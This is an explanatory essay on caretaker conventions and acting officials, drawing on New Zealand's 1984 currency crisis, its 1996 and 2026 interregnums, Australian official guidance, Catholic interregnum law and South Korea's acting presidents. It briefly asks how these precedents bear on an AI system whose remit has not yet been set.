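# Caretaker conventions and acting officials as precedents for restrained interim authority

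## What interim authority is and why it is restrained

Interim authority is power that someone holds temporarily, while their right to decide has lapsed, is in dispute or is not yet settled. The most familiar example is a caretaker government, whose ministers stay on through an election, or after losing one, until it is clear who governs next. The cardinals who run the Catholic Church between popes also hold interim authority, as does a deputy who fills in when an agency head resigns.

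A caretaker government normally keeps all its legal power. New Zealand's Cabinet Manual, a handbook from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes such a government as "still the lawful executive authority", with every power that goes with office. Its ministers can sign contracts, fill public posts and spend the money parliament has voted. Yet everyone involved expects them to leave much of that power unused. They should carry on day-to-day business under settled policies and leave large decisions to the next government.

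Legal power is what the law allows an office-holder to do, and a mandate is the recognised right to make major decisions. A government in mid-term usually has both. A caretaker has the legal power but has lost its mandate or not yet won one. Its restraint matters because a thirty-year contract it signs on its last afternoon would still be valid, and the next government would inherit it.

### How a government comes to be a caretaker

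In a parliamentary system, voters elect a house of representatives, and the government is whichever group of ministers can command a majority there. This majority support is called confidence. Ministers answer to the house for what they do, and the house can bring them down by withdrawing its confidence.

This arrangement leaves gaps. Before a general election the head of state dissolves the house, and ministers stay in their posts while there is no house. The election may give no party a majority, so that weeks of bargaining pass before anyone knows who can govern. Or the house may vote a government out in mid-term with no replacement ready. The incumbents stay on because somebody has to run the country and they are already in office. Under Britain's official rules, they are expected to show restraint in all three cases, according to *Caretaker government*, an explainer from the Institute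 for Government, a London think tank.

The length of the caretaker period depends a good deal on the voting system. Boston, Levine and colleagues (1998) recount in *Caretaker Government and the Evolution of Caretaker Conventions in New Zealand* that the country's transitions typically took no more than two weeks under first-past-the-post, where one party usually wins outright. After New Zealand's first election under proportional representation, in October 1996, a caretaker government stayed in office for two months.

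The main restraint on ministers during these periods is a constitutional convention, a rule of political conduct that officeholders accept as binding though courts do not generally enforce it. The British scholar Ivor Jennings gave the standard test for a convention: a common practice, a belief among the people concerned that they must follow it, and a good reason for it. Under the caretaker convention, a government without a clear mandate runs routine business and avoids binding its successor. Australia's official *Guidance on Caretaker Conventions* (2024), from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), states that its conventions "are not legally binding".

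Judges generally avoid enforcing such rules, so a minister who ignores the convention risks bad press, and the same treatment from the other side after the next change of government, but seldom a lawsuit. In the *Miller* case of 2017, the UK Supreme Court described judges as "neither the parents nor the guardians of political conventions". The blog post *Too Conventional* (2017) criticises this passage for barely explaining why law and politics must be kept apart. The Institute for Government notes that in Britain the prime minister enforces the restrictions and a government that breaks them faces no explicit consequences. Israel is an exception because its courts do hear such cases.

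The convention is also fairly recent. *The First 'Caretaker' Government* (Blore, 2024) traces the word to a dinner speech in June 1885. Gladstone's Liberal government had just fallen, and Lord Salisbury's Conservatives were about to take office without a majority. A new law had extended the vote from about a third of adult men to about two-thirds, and the new voters would first vote in November. Joseph Chamberlain, from the outgoing cabinet, told the diners he saw no reason why the Conservatives should not stay on "as caretakers on the premises" until the new tenants were ready. He meant it as an insult. Salisbury's ministers did not feel bound by it, and they started a war in Burma that November.

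Winston Churchill accepted the "caretaker" label in May 1945, when his wartime coalition broke up and he formed a new government to last until the election. He promised to keep to routine matters, and he involved his opponent Clement Attlee in the Potsdam negotiations in case Attlee won, which he did. But Churchill did not consult Attlee before agreeing on Britain's behalf to the use of atomic bombs against Japan. Blore dates the modern convention to sometime between the 1950s and the 1980s.

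### The reasons for restraint

PM&C gives two reasons for the Australian practice. First, once the governor-general dissolves the house, it cannot hold ministers to account by questioning them, censuring them or voting them out. Second, any general election may change the government, and the new government may inherit decisions made during the campaign that it opposed.

These reasons do not always apply together. A government certain to win re-election still has no house to answer to, so the accountability reason applies but the other hardly does. The reverse can be true after the election, when a new house may be sitting and able to question ministers every day while the parties are still arguing over who will form the next government. History suggests that the convention's practical importance depends in large part on the prospect of a change of government. In Australia, Blore notes, the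 convention largely stagnated during Robert Menzies's long premiership, because few people expected him to lose, and it regained relevance towards the end of the 1960s.

In *Constitutional Transitions*, Weill (2011) criticizes the small literature on caretakers for focusing so much on writing rules for them that it assumed the case for restraint without examining it. In a second article, *Judicial Review of Constitutional Transitions*, Weill names two grounds for doubting an outgoing government's authority. The first is democratic. The second is what economists call an agency problem, since people who act for others may serve them less well once they are about to leave and have little to gain or lose.

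There is some evidence for the agency problem in town halls. *Lame-duck governments disrupt the bureaucracy and service delivery before leaving office*, a study of Brazilian municipalities, examines the period between a mayor's election defeat and the winner taking office. (A lame duck is an official still in office after a successor has been elected or departure has become certain.) In the last quarter of the mayor's term, home visits by nurses and doctors, prenatal check-ups, consultations with infants and immunisations all fell, by between 8 and 39%. The study attributes the drop partly to staff turnover and disrupted transport, and partly to politicians and senior officials being less able or willing to monitor their subordinates. This supports the worry about accountability, but it also shows that outgoing governments can neglect the routine work a caretaker is supposed to keep going,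 which rules against big decisions do not prevent.

Blore suspects there is a deeper reason for restraint than the official ones, which he calls impaired legitimacy. Salisbury's government in 1885 answered to a House of Commons, but that house represented only a minority of adult men, and a much larger electorate was about to choose a new one. Churchill's government in 1945 also had a sitting parliament for its first weeks, but voters had elected that parliament ten years earlier. If Blore is right, a government that answers to an institution may still lack a mandate, because the institution's own claim may be weak. But this view doesn't clearly limit which governments should be restrained, since almost any government has critics who think its mandate defective. After the close British election of 1950, newspapers called Attlee's returned government a caretaker because it had won a majority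 of seats on a minority of the votes. The modern convention avoids that argument by tying restraint to things people can check, such as the date on which the house dissolved.

Official guidance also tends to include rules with a different purpose, such as limits on government advertising during a campaign. Those rules protect fair competition between the parties, and *Caretaker conventions* (Menzies and Tiernan, 2015) describes the conventions as a whole as moderating the advantages of incumbency. Fair competition is valuable, but it has little to do with who should make a hard-to-reverse decision.

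In a 1994 book, the political scientists Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle compared 14 parliamentary democracies. Boston and colleagues report that, in this comparison, every country except Germany, Ireland and Fourth Republic France (1946 to 1958) had a convention against caretakers making important decisions. The survey is old, and it doesn't measure how well caretakers followed these conventions.

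Germany and Ireland are the two exceptions. Germany has had less need of a convention because its parliament can remove a chancellor in mid-term only by electing a successor in the same vote, called the constructive vote of no confidence, and because its elections since the war have mostly made the next government obvious. Ireland has needed a convention but not had one. In Laver's judgement, its caretakers made free use of their full powers, including to appoint people to public boards for political reasons. Laver proposed that Ireland copy the German vote and write a limit on caretakers into its constitution.

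### Three situations

Sometimes nobody knows who the successor will be, because the votes are not in or the parties are still bargaining. The holder of power then has no one to take instructions from, and the main options are to wait, find a stopgap or consult several parties at once.

When the successor is known but has not yet taken office, the outgoing government can ask it what to do. New Zealand adopted this approach after a currency crisis in 1984. Its Cabinet Manual now requires the outgoing government to act on the incoming government's advice, even if it disagrees, where a matter is too important to wait. This duty is more demanding than restraint because it can oblige ministers to carry out a policy they have just campaigned against.

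In the remaining situation, a single post falls vacant and someone fills it temporarily. This can happen without an election, and the government may still have a valid mandate. The question is whether the stand-in may use all the powers of the post. United States law mainly limits who may serve as an acting official and for how long, while the Catholic Church has detailed rules limiting what the stand-in may do.

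When a diocese is vacant, the Vatican's Code of Canon Law gives the priest in charge the powers of a bishop, with some exceptions, but sets a very strict rule: "nothing is to be altered". He also may not destroy or change any document in the diocesan files, which protects the next bishop's knowledge as well as his freedom to decide. When the papacy is vacant, *Universi Dominici Gregis* (John Paul II, 1996) withholds the pope's powers from the College of Cardinals, which may handle only ordinary business and matters that cannot be postponed. If the College exercises a papal power beyond what the document expressly permits, the act is void. This limit is much firmer than a convention, but it leaves the cardinals some discretion, because they decide by majority what cannot be postponed and settle any doubt about what the rules mean.

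South Korea recently showed how badly things can go when no such rules exist. In December 2024 the National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk-yeol for declaring martial law. This suspended him from office, and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president. The Constitutional Court had to decide whether to remove Yoon permanently, but three of its nine seats were empty. The Assembly selects the judges for those three seats, and the president formally appoints them. *Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea* (Won, 2025) describes what happened next. Han refused to appoint the Assembly's three choices until the parties agreed, and the Assembly impeached him as well. His replacement, the finance minister Choi Sang-mok, appointed two of the three. In February 2025 the court ruled unanimously that withholding the third appointment violated the Assembly's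 right to select judges.

By April the court had removed Yoon and reinstated Han, who now reversed course. Less than two months before a presidential election, he named two judges to seats that the president fills by personal choice. The court suspended those appointments within days. Han maintained that the constitution places no separate restrictions on an acting president, according to *Acting President Han vetoes Assembly's bill on Constitutional Court appointments*. The court did not quite reject this. It said it could not definitively conclude that an acting president had the authority to make the appointments, according to Udaya News' *South Korean Constitutional Court accepts injunction against acting President's nomination*.

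So the court faulted acting presidents both for refusing to appoint judges and for appointing them. The rulings can be reconciled by looking at who had the right to choose the judges. The Assembly had already chosen the first three, so an acting president who blocked them was substituting his own judgement for the Assembly's. The last two were for an elected president to choose, and one would soon be in office. On this reading, restraint sometimes requires action. But the second ruling was only a provisional order and left the general question open.

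### Two aims that can conflict

People who defend caretaker restraint usually want to keep policy as it was when the government lost its mandate and to leave the successor's choices open. Most of the time, a caretaker can serve both aims by signing no major agreements, making no important appointments and starting nothing new.

A caretaker government is supposed to preserve existing policy and keep its successor's choices open, but these aims conflict when existing policy is about to produce a commitment. Boston and colleagues describe a case from New Zealand's two-month interregnum in 1996, when a regional health authority was negotiating a heart surgery contract that involved a private provider. Existing policy left such contracts to the authority, so keeping policy unchanged meant letting it sign. But New Zealand First, the party whose support would decide the next government, had campaigned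 against private involvement in public health services. The health minister, Jenny Shipley, told the authority to defer its decision. This kept the choice open for the next government but overrode the policy she was supposed to preserve.

Boston and colleagues think she was almost certainly right. Some of the officials and academics at a seminar the following April took a stricter line, that a caretaker should not disturb any pre-election policy without authority from the new parliament. They had a point, because a minister who may halt existing policies to protect a successor's freedom has a good deal of discretion and can use it selectively. But their rule would have let the contract go ahead only because the negotiations had started before the election. Deferring it left the next government free to sign or refuse, and preserving that choice seems the better test when delay does little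 harm. Sometimes delay does more harm, though. During the same weeks ministers put off dealing with a deepening financial crisis at Capital Coast Health, a public hospital company in Wellington, and a deficit that grows for two months also narrows a successor's options.

An AI system can be in a comparable position. It may have the technical means to act, and work in front of it, before anyone with the right to do so has settled what it is for or how far its authority runs. What may it decide while the people entitled to set its remit have not done so? The human precedents differ mainly in how they answer five questions:

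1. When does the restraint start, and when does it end?
2. What may the interim holder not do?
3. What happens to a decision that cannot wait?
4. Who judges whether a decision falls within the limits?
5. What follows if the holder oversteps them?

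## New Zealand: the 1984 currency crisis and the rule that followed

New Zealand answered several of these questions in a few days in July 1984, after its defeated prime minister refused the incoming party's request to devalue the currency.

Robert Muldoon, the National Party leader, was both prime minister and finance minister. He had a majority of one seat, and when one of his MPs said she would vote against the party on certain issues, he called an early election. He announced it late on the evening of 14 June, according to RNZ's *Crisis* (2017), and set the vote for 14 July. Many currency dealers suspected that a Labour government would devalue the New Zealand dollar by lowering its official price in other currencies.

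At the time, the government fixed the exchange rate, and the Reserve Bank, the country's central bank, had to buy and sell foreign currency at that rate. *From Run to Float* (1989), a history of the period's exchange rate policy, calls this a "one-way bet". A dealer who changed NZ$100 into American dollars before a 20% devaluation could change them back afterwards for NZ$125. If no devaluation came, the dealer lost very little. The Reserve Bank, and ultimately the taxpayer, paid for the dealers' profits.

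On Friday 15 June dealers bought $256 million of foreign currency, which left the Bank with only $240 million in liquid reserves. Two days later officials advised Muldoon to devalue by 15%. He took their second choice instead and had the Bank sell foreign currency forward, which means promising to deliver it later at a price agreed now. The rush slowed, and Muldoon cited this as evidence that he had solved the problem, but the Bank's obligations were growing. By the day after the election they came to $1,222 million, with $1,025 million due before the end of August. After a 20% devaluation, contracts of that size would cost the Bank about $300 million. Nobody regarded Muldoon as a caretaker in June, but his decision that month left a large bill for whoever would be governing in August.

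Jim McLay, the deputy prime minister and attorney general, recalled in *1984 And All That* (McLay, 2012) that Muldoon had not told the cabinet about the June advice to devalue.

### Three days in July

Labour, led by David Lange, won easily on Saturday 14 July. But no Labour minister could take office until officials had certified the final results, at least ten days later. Muldoon stayed in charge in the meantime.

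On Sunday officials telephoned Muldoon to ask for a meeting, and he refused. They warned him that the foreign exchange market could not open the next day without a devaluation. He told them they could close it if they liked, but he would not devalue. The Reserve Bank suspended dealing. Dealers had been taking about $100 million a day out of the reserves in the week before the election, and $180 million on the Friday. Officials calculated that at this pace the reserves would be gone within seven days.

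Accounts differ on how close the country came to disaster. RNZ describes New Zealand as in danger of defaulting on its loan repayments. Croaking Cassandra's *not on the brink of bankruptcy* (2024), by a former Reserve Bank economist, argues that advisers had long thought the dollar overvalued but had no sense of imminent crisis until Muldoon called the election. The figures seem to fit the economist's view. The Bank was short of foreign currency mainly because dealers were betting on a devaluation, and devaluing would end the bet. Still, the decision could hardly wait ten days, because closing the market was a temporary measure that a trading country could not keep up for long.

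On Monday 16 July Muldoon telephoned Lange and proposed a joint statement that there would be no devaluation. Lange wanted to hear from the officials first, and after they briefed him he decided to devalue. He assumed the officials would tell Muldoon, and they assumed he would, so nobody did. On the evening news Lange complained that Muldoon was refusing his advice. Muldoon, who had waited in his office all day for a call, then went on television and said, "I am not going to devalue so long as I am Minister of Finance." Lange replied that the country now had a constitutional crisis and called on the National Party to stop its leader.

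Muldoon was obstinate, as most accounts emphasize, but when Lange first accused him of refusing advice, he had not received any. Muldoon was also right that he still held the legal power to decide. He argued that the election had caused the pressure on the dollar and that the pressure would pass once both leaders ruled out a devaluation. Officials and most other observers thought he was wrong. The main weakness in his position was that he had lost the election, so his view of the exchange rate no longer mattered.

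McLay learned of the interview when his wife rang him and held the telephone to the television. Three senior ministers soon arrived at his office, and they agreed that a defeated government should carry out its successor's wishes if necessary. They planned to press Muldoon to comply and, if he refused, to take the matter to the cabinet. If he still refused, McLay would advise the governor-general, who represents the monarch and formally appoints ministers, to dismiss Muldoon and make McLay prime minister for the few remaining days. McLay would start nothing new and do whatever Labour asked.

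According to later reports, the ministers planned to resign together. McLay denies this and makes the good point that no Labour MP could yet become a minister, so a mass resignation would have left Muldoon as the only one. McLay also resolved to give up any claim to the party leadership if the plan went ahead, so that nobody could accuse him of acting out of ambition.

He saw Muldoon at eight the next morning and told him that, under a constitutional convention, a defeated government was only a caretaker and had to act as the new government asked. He cited a precedent from Australia, where Malcolm Fraser's defeated government had devalued at its successor's request the year before. They argued for about fifteen minutes before Muldoon said that Lange's refusal to join him in a statement had made devaluation inevitable, which let him give way without conceding the constitutional point. Muldoon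 presented the change to his cabinet as his own decision. The government devalued the dollar by 20% and the exchange market reopened, as the NZ Herald recounts. Labour took office on 26 July.

McLay had been bluffing about the convention. He had searched that night for a rule requiring an outgoing government to act on its successor's advice and had found none. Geoffrey Palmer, Lange's deputy, researched the same question and reached the same conclusion. By Jennings's test for a convention, McLay had a good reason for the rule and some colleagues who felt bound by it, but no established practice in New Zealand. In 2012 he admitted, without apology, that he had stretched things.

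Boston and colleagues accept that nobody in New Zealand had stated this duty in that form before, but they judge Muldoon "plainly wrong". They argue that conventions often just spell out what most people would consider reasonable, and that a government that has clearly lost should defer to its successor on urgent matters. This reasoning is persuasive, but it also means that McLay's argument drew much of its strength from the threat that Muldoon's own ministers, who were ready to remove him, would do so. The governor-general later told McLay that he would have acted on his advice.

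To enforce the new rule, McLay consulted Muldoon's officials without Muldoon's knowledge and sent a message to the governor-general's office. He concedes that he probably had no right to do either. McLay had replaced Muldoon as party leader by the end of November.

### From a press statement to the Cabinet Manual

McLay put the rule into a press statement that same Tuesday, partly so that Muldoon could not go back on it. He wrote that a defeated government should undertake no new policy initiatives during a transition. On any matter too important to wait, it should act on the incoming government's advice even if it disagrees.

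The Labour government then set up a committee of officials to review the constitution. Its first report, in 1986, used almost the same words as McLay's statement. Parliament also passed the Constitution Act that year, with procedures for swearing in a new government quickly, so a defeated prime minister would normally have less time to cause trouble. When power changed hands again in October 1990, about six years after McLay had improvised the convention overnight, National and Labour both explicitly accepted it. The Cabinet Office also included it in its manual. It probably helped that McLay belonged to the losing side and had used the rule against his own leader.

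McLay's rule depended on knowing who the next government would be, as everyone did in 1984. After the election of November 1993 this was unclear, because neither main party had a majority on election night and several close seats depended on votes still to be counted. Within days, the Cabinet Office issued a circular stating that ministers should hold off on significant decisions. If something was urgent, they should use an interim measure without a long-term commitment, and if that would not work, they should decide only after consulting opposition leaders. The final count gave National a narrow majority, and the caretaker period was over in less than two weeks.

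Voters had also just chosen proportional representation in a referendum, so officials expected more elections without a clear winner. In 1995 the State Services Commission, which oversaw the public service, published guidance saying that a caretaker government "may consult other parties" on an urgent matter of long-term significance. The Cabinet Manual now has the firmer rule that the government must consult them before acting.

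### The rule today

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet divides the caretaker convention into two arms, one for when the next government is not yet known and one for when it is. The convention applies after every general election until a new administration takes office, and in mid-term if the government has clearly lost the confidence of the House.

An election campaign alone does not trigger the caretaker convention, although governments have usually shown some restraint in the last three months or so before a vote, for instance on important appointments and advertising. In September 2026, for example, ministers put off decisions on 18 proposed council mergers until early 2027 and said they would take them up then only if voters returned the coalition, according to NEWS WIRE's *Government pauses New Zealand council mergers until after the election* (2026). Boston and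 colleagues would prefer the Australian approach, in which the full convention starts as soon as the house dissolves.

When nobody knows who will govern next, routine administration continues and ministers may generally carry out policies they settled before the caretaker period. Other matters need more care. DPMC lists controversial issues, emergencies, new policies, changes to existing ones, and anything with long-term effects that would limit the next government's freedom of action, such as a major contract or appointment. For these, ministers should go through three steps in order:

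1. Defer the decision if possible.
2. If it cannot wait, or can no longer wait, use a holding arrangement that makes no longer-term commitment, such as extending a board member's appointment or rolling over a contract for a short time.
3. If that is impossible too, decide only after consulting other parties to establish whether a majority of the House supports the proposal.

The words "can no longer wait" matter in a long caretaker period because a decision that ministers could safely put off in the first week may be urgent by the eighth. In the third step, the caretaker seeks majority support in the newly elected House for this one decision, because it has no mandate of its own. New Zealand's duty to consult is stricter than Australia's. DPMC does not say what ministers should do if an urgent proposal has no majority, although the purpose of the consultation suggests that they should look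 for another proposal.

During the caretaker period, ministers can usually carry out decisions they made before it began, even significant ones, because they had a mandate when they made them. If carrying out such a decision would be difficult or impossible to reverse, DPMC advises that it "may be appropriate" to consult other parties first. This is weaker than the third step. A government that approved the demolition of a public building in August could still demolish it in November, and consulting other parties would only be suggested. For the successor, it makes little difference whether ministers made an irreversible decision before or after the election if they could have waited to carry it out.

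Under McLay's press statement, an outgoing government whose successor is known must start nothing new and must follow the incoming government's advice on any matter too significant to delay. The second duty is narrow. In July 1984 Labour could use it to get a devaluation, but not to make Muldoon enact Labour's manifesto, because most of the manifesto could wait ten days.

The government itself makes most of the judgments about how the convention applies. Officials refer doubtful cases to their minister, who decides how to apply it and should raise any remaining doubt with the cabinet or the prime minister. The Secretary of the Cabinet, a senior official, can give guidance. Where a statute leaves a decision solely to an official, that official should observe the same principles. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet expects state-owned companies and other public bodies to do so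 as far as their legal duties allow. Ministers must get clearance from the prime minister or the cabinet before approaching another political party, and the prime minister has the final say on what the convention requires.

This would not have been much protection against Muldoon, whose whole case was that the dollar did not need an urgent devaluation. Under today's rule, a prime minister in his position could accept the duty to follow the incoming government's advice on urgent matters but deny that the matter was urgent. The written rule would give his colleagues a clearer argument than McLay had, but they would still have to be willing to confront him. The manual also sets no penalty for a caretaker government that refuses to follow the convention. Neville (2026), in *Wtf is going on and other burning post-election questions, answered*, writes that history will probably not look kindly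 on such a government, and gives Muldoon as the example.

### Fifty-nine days in 1996

The first election under proportional representation, on 12 October 1996, gave National 44 of the 120 seats and Labour 37. New Zealand First, a centrist party with 17 seats, held the balance of power and negotiated with both. It chose National on 10 December, 59 days after the vote. No New Zealand government has taken longer to form since.

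Ministers had prepared for a long wait by bringing forward as many decisions as they could before the election. This made the caretaker period easier to manage, but it is a doubtful kind of restraint, because a decision rushed through in September can bind the next government as firmly as one made in November. The best defence of the practice is that ministers still had a mandate in September.

During the two months, work on the next budget largely stopped and senior ministers spent much of their time on the coalition talks. Boston and colleagues found that most ministers took a cautious view of their powers and that few deliberately tested the limits. They also credit luck, because no international crisis or divisive domestic event forced a major decision. The period therefore tested the rule for a long time but not very severely, and the difficult cases were mostly about how to treat existing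 policies.

The best-known example is Jenny Shipley's deferral of the heart surgery contract. The deferral overrode existing policy, but it was well justified under the three steps because the contract could bind the next government and could wait. The most serious objection is that she did not consult widely, when she could easily have called the other parties.

A similar problem arose when Bill English, the minister for state-owned health companies, directed the Hawke's Bay company not to close wards at Hastings hospital. This too reversed an existing policy. But keeping the wards open works well as a holding arrangement, because a new government can close an open ward more easily than it can reopen one after the staff have gone.

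Wyatt Creech, the education minister, had the opposite difficulty. He delayed announcing the annual funding for universities and other tertiary institutions while he consulted the opposition parties, which made it harder for those institutions to plan for 1997. Boston and colleagues question whether he needed to. Parliament had already voted most of the money, the ministry had made its recommendations before the election, and the other parties were unlikely to object. The announcement looks like routine administration, and delaying it protected very little for the next government.

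Other ministers also differed on which decisions required consultation. Maurice Williamson, the transport minister, sought support from Labour and New Zealand First before attending a ministers' conference in Australia. The defence minister, Paul East, agreed to consult other parties on aid for a humanitarian crisis in Africa. The government also withdrew from a case before the Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, largely because New Zealand First had asked it to.

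That last decision is the most troubling, because dropping a case can be hard to undo and the request came from the party whose support National needed. Boston and colleagues note that the talks put ministers under pressure to avoid anything that might upset New Zealand First. From outside, a minister who observes the convention by deferring to the next government's likely policy can look the same as one who is bargaining by giving a prospective partner what it wants. All the parties could have judged for themselves if they had known about each request and reply, which is one reason to prefer wide consultation to private talks with one party.

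Government departments adjusted to the convention without much difficulty, but many people in state companies and other public bodies outside the departments thought they could carry on as usual. Some of these bodies' boards and senior managers lobbied the coalition negotiators on behalf of their own organisations.

### Pragmatists and constitutionalists

Colin James, who wrote about the April 1997 seminar on caretaker government, divided the officials and academics there into pragmatists and constitutionalists.

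The pragmatists were the majority. They worried about caretakers doing too little as well as too much, and wanted them to use their legal authority where a decision was needed. To judge whether ministers had to consult, the pragmatists would ask whether a matter was politically significant, whether the proposal was likely to win a majority in parliament, and how easily a later government could reverse it. They thought ministers should certainly consult on a controversial decision that would be hard to undo, but could act without much consultation on minor matters, and on significant ones if the parties' published policies already pointed to a clear majority.

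The constitutionalists took the stricter line on Shipley's intervention. They thought she needed the "imprimatur of the new Parliament to override the old", or at least extensive consultation with most of the other parties.

The constitutionalists' argument has some force, because the old policy once had a mandate and the caretaker's new one never has. But in 1996 the new parliament did not meet until the last day the law allowed, so it could not vote for nearly the whole caretaker period. Applied strictly, the constitutionalists' rule would have required ministers to let the Hastings wards close unless they first consulted very widely.

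Boston and colleagues side mostly with the pragmatists. They find the stricter view "unduly restrictive", especially if coalition talks drag on, and point out that everyone generally knows where the main parties stand. But they think caretakers should err on the side of consulting too much. This matters because the pragmatists' test lets ministers estimate a majority from party manifestos, and parties often give up parts of their manifestos during coalition talks, so asking the parties is a better guide.

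Boston and colleagues also oppose turning the convention into a detailed legal code. They doubt anyone could write sensible rules for every situation, and they expect a rigid code to do more harm than ministers' mistakes under a flexible convention. They would rather limit how long the problem lasts, for example by making the new parliament meet sooner so that it could approve or reject a caretaker's urgent proposals. They accept that a very long caretaker period would need looser limits, as in the Netherlands.

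### The rule in 2023 and 2026

The interregnum after the October 2023 election fell between the two arms of the caretaker convention. Labour had lost and Christopher Luxon of National was expected to be prime minister, but National was still negotiating with two smaller parties, ACT and New Zealand First. A month into the interregnum, The Spinoff, an online magazine, reported that the outgoing government had sent the caretaker deputy prime minister to a meeting of Pacific leaders together with National's most recent foreign affairs minister. It also issued statements on the war in Gaza only after consulting the likely incoming government. Andrew Geddis, a constitutional law scholar at the University of Otago, thought the convention was working as expected and noted that the parties differed little on foreign policy.

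Immigration decisions were harder. The associate minister normally decides individual residency applications that need special permission. She kept deciding cases in which a tribunal had made a recommendation, but left the others for her successor. Each of these affected only one family, but they were piling up, and the applicants were anxious for answers. After a month the prime minister's office was considering whether decisions on them should resume. Delay in such cases does the government little harm, and the applicants have no part in the coalition talks.

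Sometimes a decision cannot really be deferred. Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in early November 2023. After applying the caretaker convention, New Zealand's officials decided to stay away, and its deputy high commissioner in London attended as an observer. New Zealand did not sign the summit's declaration, though it could do so later. It could not postpone the summit, so in practice waiting for a new government meant missing the discussion.

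New Zealand voted again on 7 November 2026, and a month later it still had no new government. The final count gave the three governing parties, National, ACT and New Zealand First, 65 seats. Labour, the Greens, Te Pāti Māori and a smaller party called Opportunity also won 65 between them, according to NEWS WIRE's *Chris Hipkins puts off a decision on his Labour leadership* (2026). The governing parties therefore need Opportunity to stay in power. Labour has again ruled out working with New Zealand First, despite a letter from a forum of tribal leaders urging the two to talk, as Oliver (2026) reports in *What the hell is going on with Labour and NZ First?*

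Neville reports that by 4 December the negotiating teams were meeting several times a day, though Opportunity and New Zealand First were avoiding each other. The talks have no deadline. If they last until 5 January 2027, they will match the 59 days taken in 1996.

The tied result makes the third step of the convention unusually demanding. The governing parties hold exactly half the seats, so they need at least one party from outside the government to establish majority support for an urgent decision. Opportunity is the obvious party to ask, but they are also bargaining with it, which brings back the problem of 1996.

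Luxon's main visible act as caretaker has been to reassign ministerial posts. Five ministers with 22 portfolios, including the finance minister, Nicola Willis, are no longer MPs and were due to leave office at the end of Tuesday 8 December. Neville had thought Luxon might offer some of the portfolios to ACT and New Zealand First as a goodwill gesture during the talks. 1News' *Luxon steps in as acting finance minister as five ministers depart* (2026) reports that he instead gave each one to an acting minister from the party that already held it, citing the 2023 coalition agreements. The government said that the arrangements were interim and gave no indication of who would hold the posts later. Keeping each portfolio with the same party was the more restrained choice, since it filled the vacancies and kept them out of the bargaining. 1News' *Seymour says Luxon played caretaker reshuffle 'with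 a really straight bat'* (2026) reports that the ACT leader, David Seymour, approved.

Luxon took the finance portfolio himself. Oliver (2026), in *Luxon appoints Luxon as caretaker finance minister (among other appointments)*, points out that Muldoon was also both prime minister and finance minister. This may not matter much in ordinary times, but in a caretaker period the minister responsible for any urgent financial decision is also the person with the final say on what the convention allows.

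Oliver describes no such emergency in the first month and mentions no decision that ministers took after consulting other parties. The acting ministers may run day-to-day business but may not make significant decisions or change policy. Parliament must meet by 14 January 2027, whether or not the parties have agreed on a government, and from then on ministers could put an urgent proposal to a vote.

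## Australia: written guidance applied by officials

In New Zealand, ministers make most of the judgments under the caretaker convention. In Australia, public servants make many of them, using a 14-page guide written by officials at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The December 2024 edition was used for the May 2025 federal election. In it, the department makes agency heads responsible for observing the conventions, or the prime minister and ministers where they are involved. The department also asks each agency to choose one or two senior officials to handle questions.

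The Australian caretaker period begins when the governor-general dissolves the House of Representatives. It ends once the result is clear or, if the government has lost, once its successor takes office. The period therefore covers the campaign, unlike New Zealand's, and is usually short. *Caretaker Conventions in Australasia* (Tiernan and Menzies, 2007) describes the 39-day campaign of 2004 as unusually long. The government won that election on a Saturday and resumed normal business on the Monday.

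### From a principle to tests

PM&C applies the principle of not binding a successor by listing three things to avoid: major policy decisions likely to commit an incoming government, significant appointments, and major contracts or undertakings. The same restraint applies to international negotiations. For each, PM&C gives officials a short list of factors to consider and some alternatives for when a decision cannot wait.

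| Decision | What officials consider | If it cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Its significance for policy and resources; whether the parties are disputing it in the campaign | The minister usually consults the opposition's spokesperson |
| Appointment | The importance of the post; whether the choice is likely to be controversial | An acting appointment, or a short one that ends soon after the caretaker period; failing both, consultation on a full-term appointment |
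| Contract or grant | Its dollar value; whether it is routine; whether it carries out or entrenches something politically contentious; whether a minister must approve it | Consultation; a clause that lets the next government terminate; a warning to bidders that the tender may not go ahead |
| International negotiation | Whether it would produce a major commitment | Observer status; stating past positions only; telling the other parties that the next government must authorise any result; or agreeing a position with the opposition |

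PM&C sets no dollar threshold and leaves words such as "major" to judgment. Because political contention counts heavily, a small grant to a disputed scheme may be "major" while an expensive renewal of a department's computer services may be routine. This makes sense because ministers should not settle a question the parties have put to voters before the voters answer it. But the test also gives the opposition some influence over what the government may do, since the opposition can make a decision contentious by objecting to it.

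The lists do not directly cover how hard a decision would be to reverse. That concern appears mainly in the substitutes. An acting appointment fills the post without giving anyone a five-year term, and a termination clause lets work start without obliging the next government to finish it. Observer status, which New Zealand used at the Bletchley Park summit, lets a country stay informed without making commitments.

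The requirement to consult the opposition is limited. Under PM&C's guidance, a minister "would usually consult" the opposition before making an unavoidable major decision. The 2013 edition said little more than that, but the 2024 edition describes what proper consultation involves. The minister should explain why the decision cannot wait, make sure the opposition spokesperson knows that the government is asking for their views, allow time to discuss alternatives, and consider any suggestions. The minister does not need the opposition's agreement. PM&C's example is urgent aid to drought-affected areas, which governments have approved after consulting the opposition.

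New Zealand asks caretaker ministers to look for majority support in the new House. An Australian government has no House to turn to during an election campaign, so requiring the opposition's agreement would give its leader a veto over the response to an emergency. Prime Minister John Howard made a version of this argument in 2004, after his government sent a contingency team to Iraq in response to reports that insurgents had taken two Australians hostage. Mark Latham, the opposition leader, complained that nobody had consulted him. Howard accused Latham of trying to turn the convention into "dual government". He also argued that a cabinet committee had agreed the arrangements for hostage cases in August, before the caretaker period began.

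Howard's second point relies on a rule still in the conventions, which cover making decisions but not announcing them. A minister may therefore announce in the third week of a campaign what the cabinet decided the week before the campaign started. PM&C would prefer ministers to announce anything controversial before the dissolution. Election promises are exempt altogether. Treating decisions and announcements differently makes sense if the only aim is to protect the successor, because announcing a commitment usually adds little to it. But it lets a government save up good news for the campaign, and outsiders often cannot tell when ministers made a decision.

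### Fraser's undertakings in 1975

For a long time, the caretaker guidance was a letter from the prime minister to ministers. In 1951 Robert Menzies told his colleagues to carry on ordinary administration but not to decide contentious matters "without first referring the matter to myself". Such letters were established practice by 1961, according to Tiernan and Menzies.

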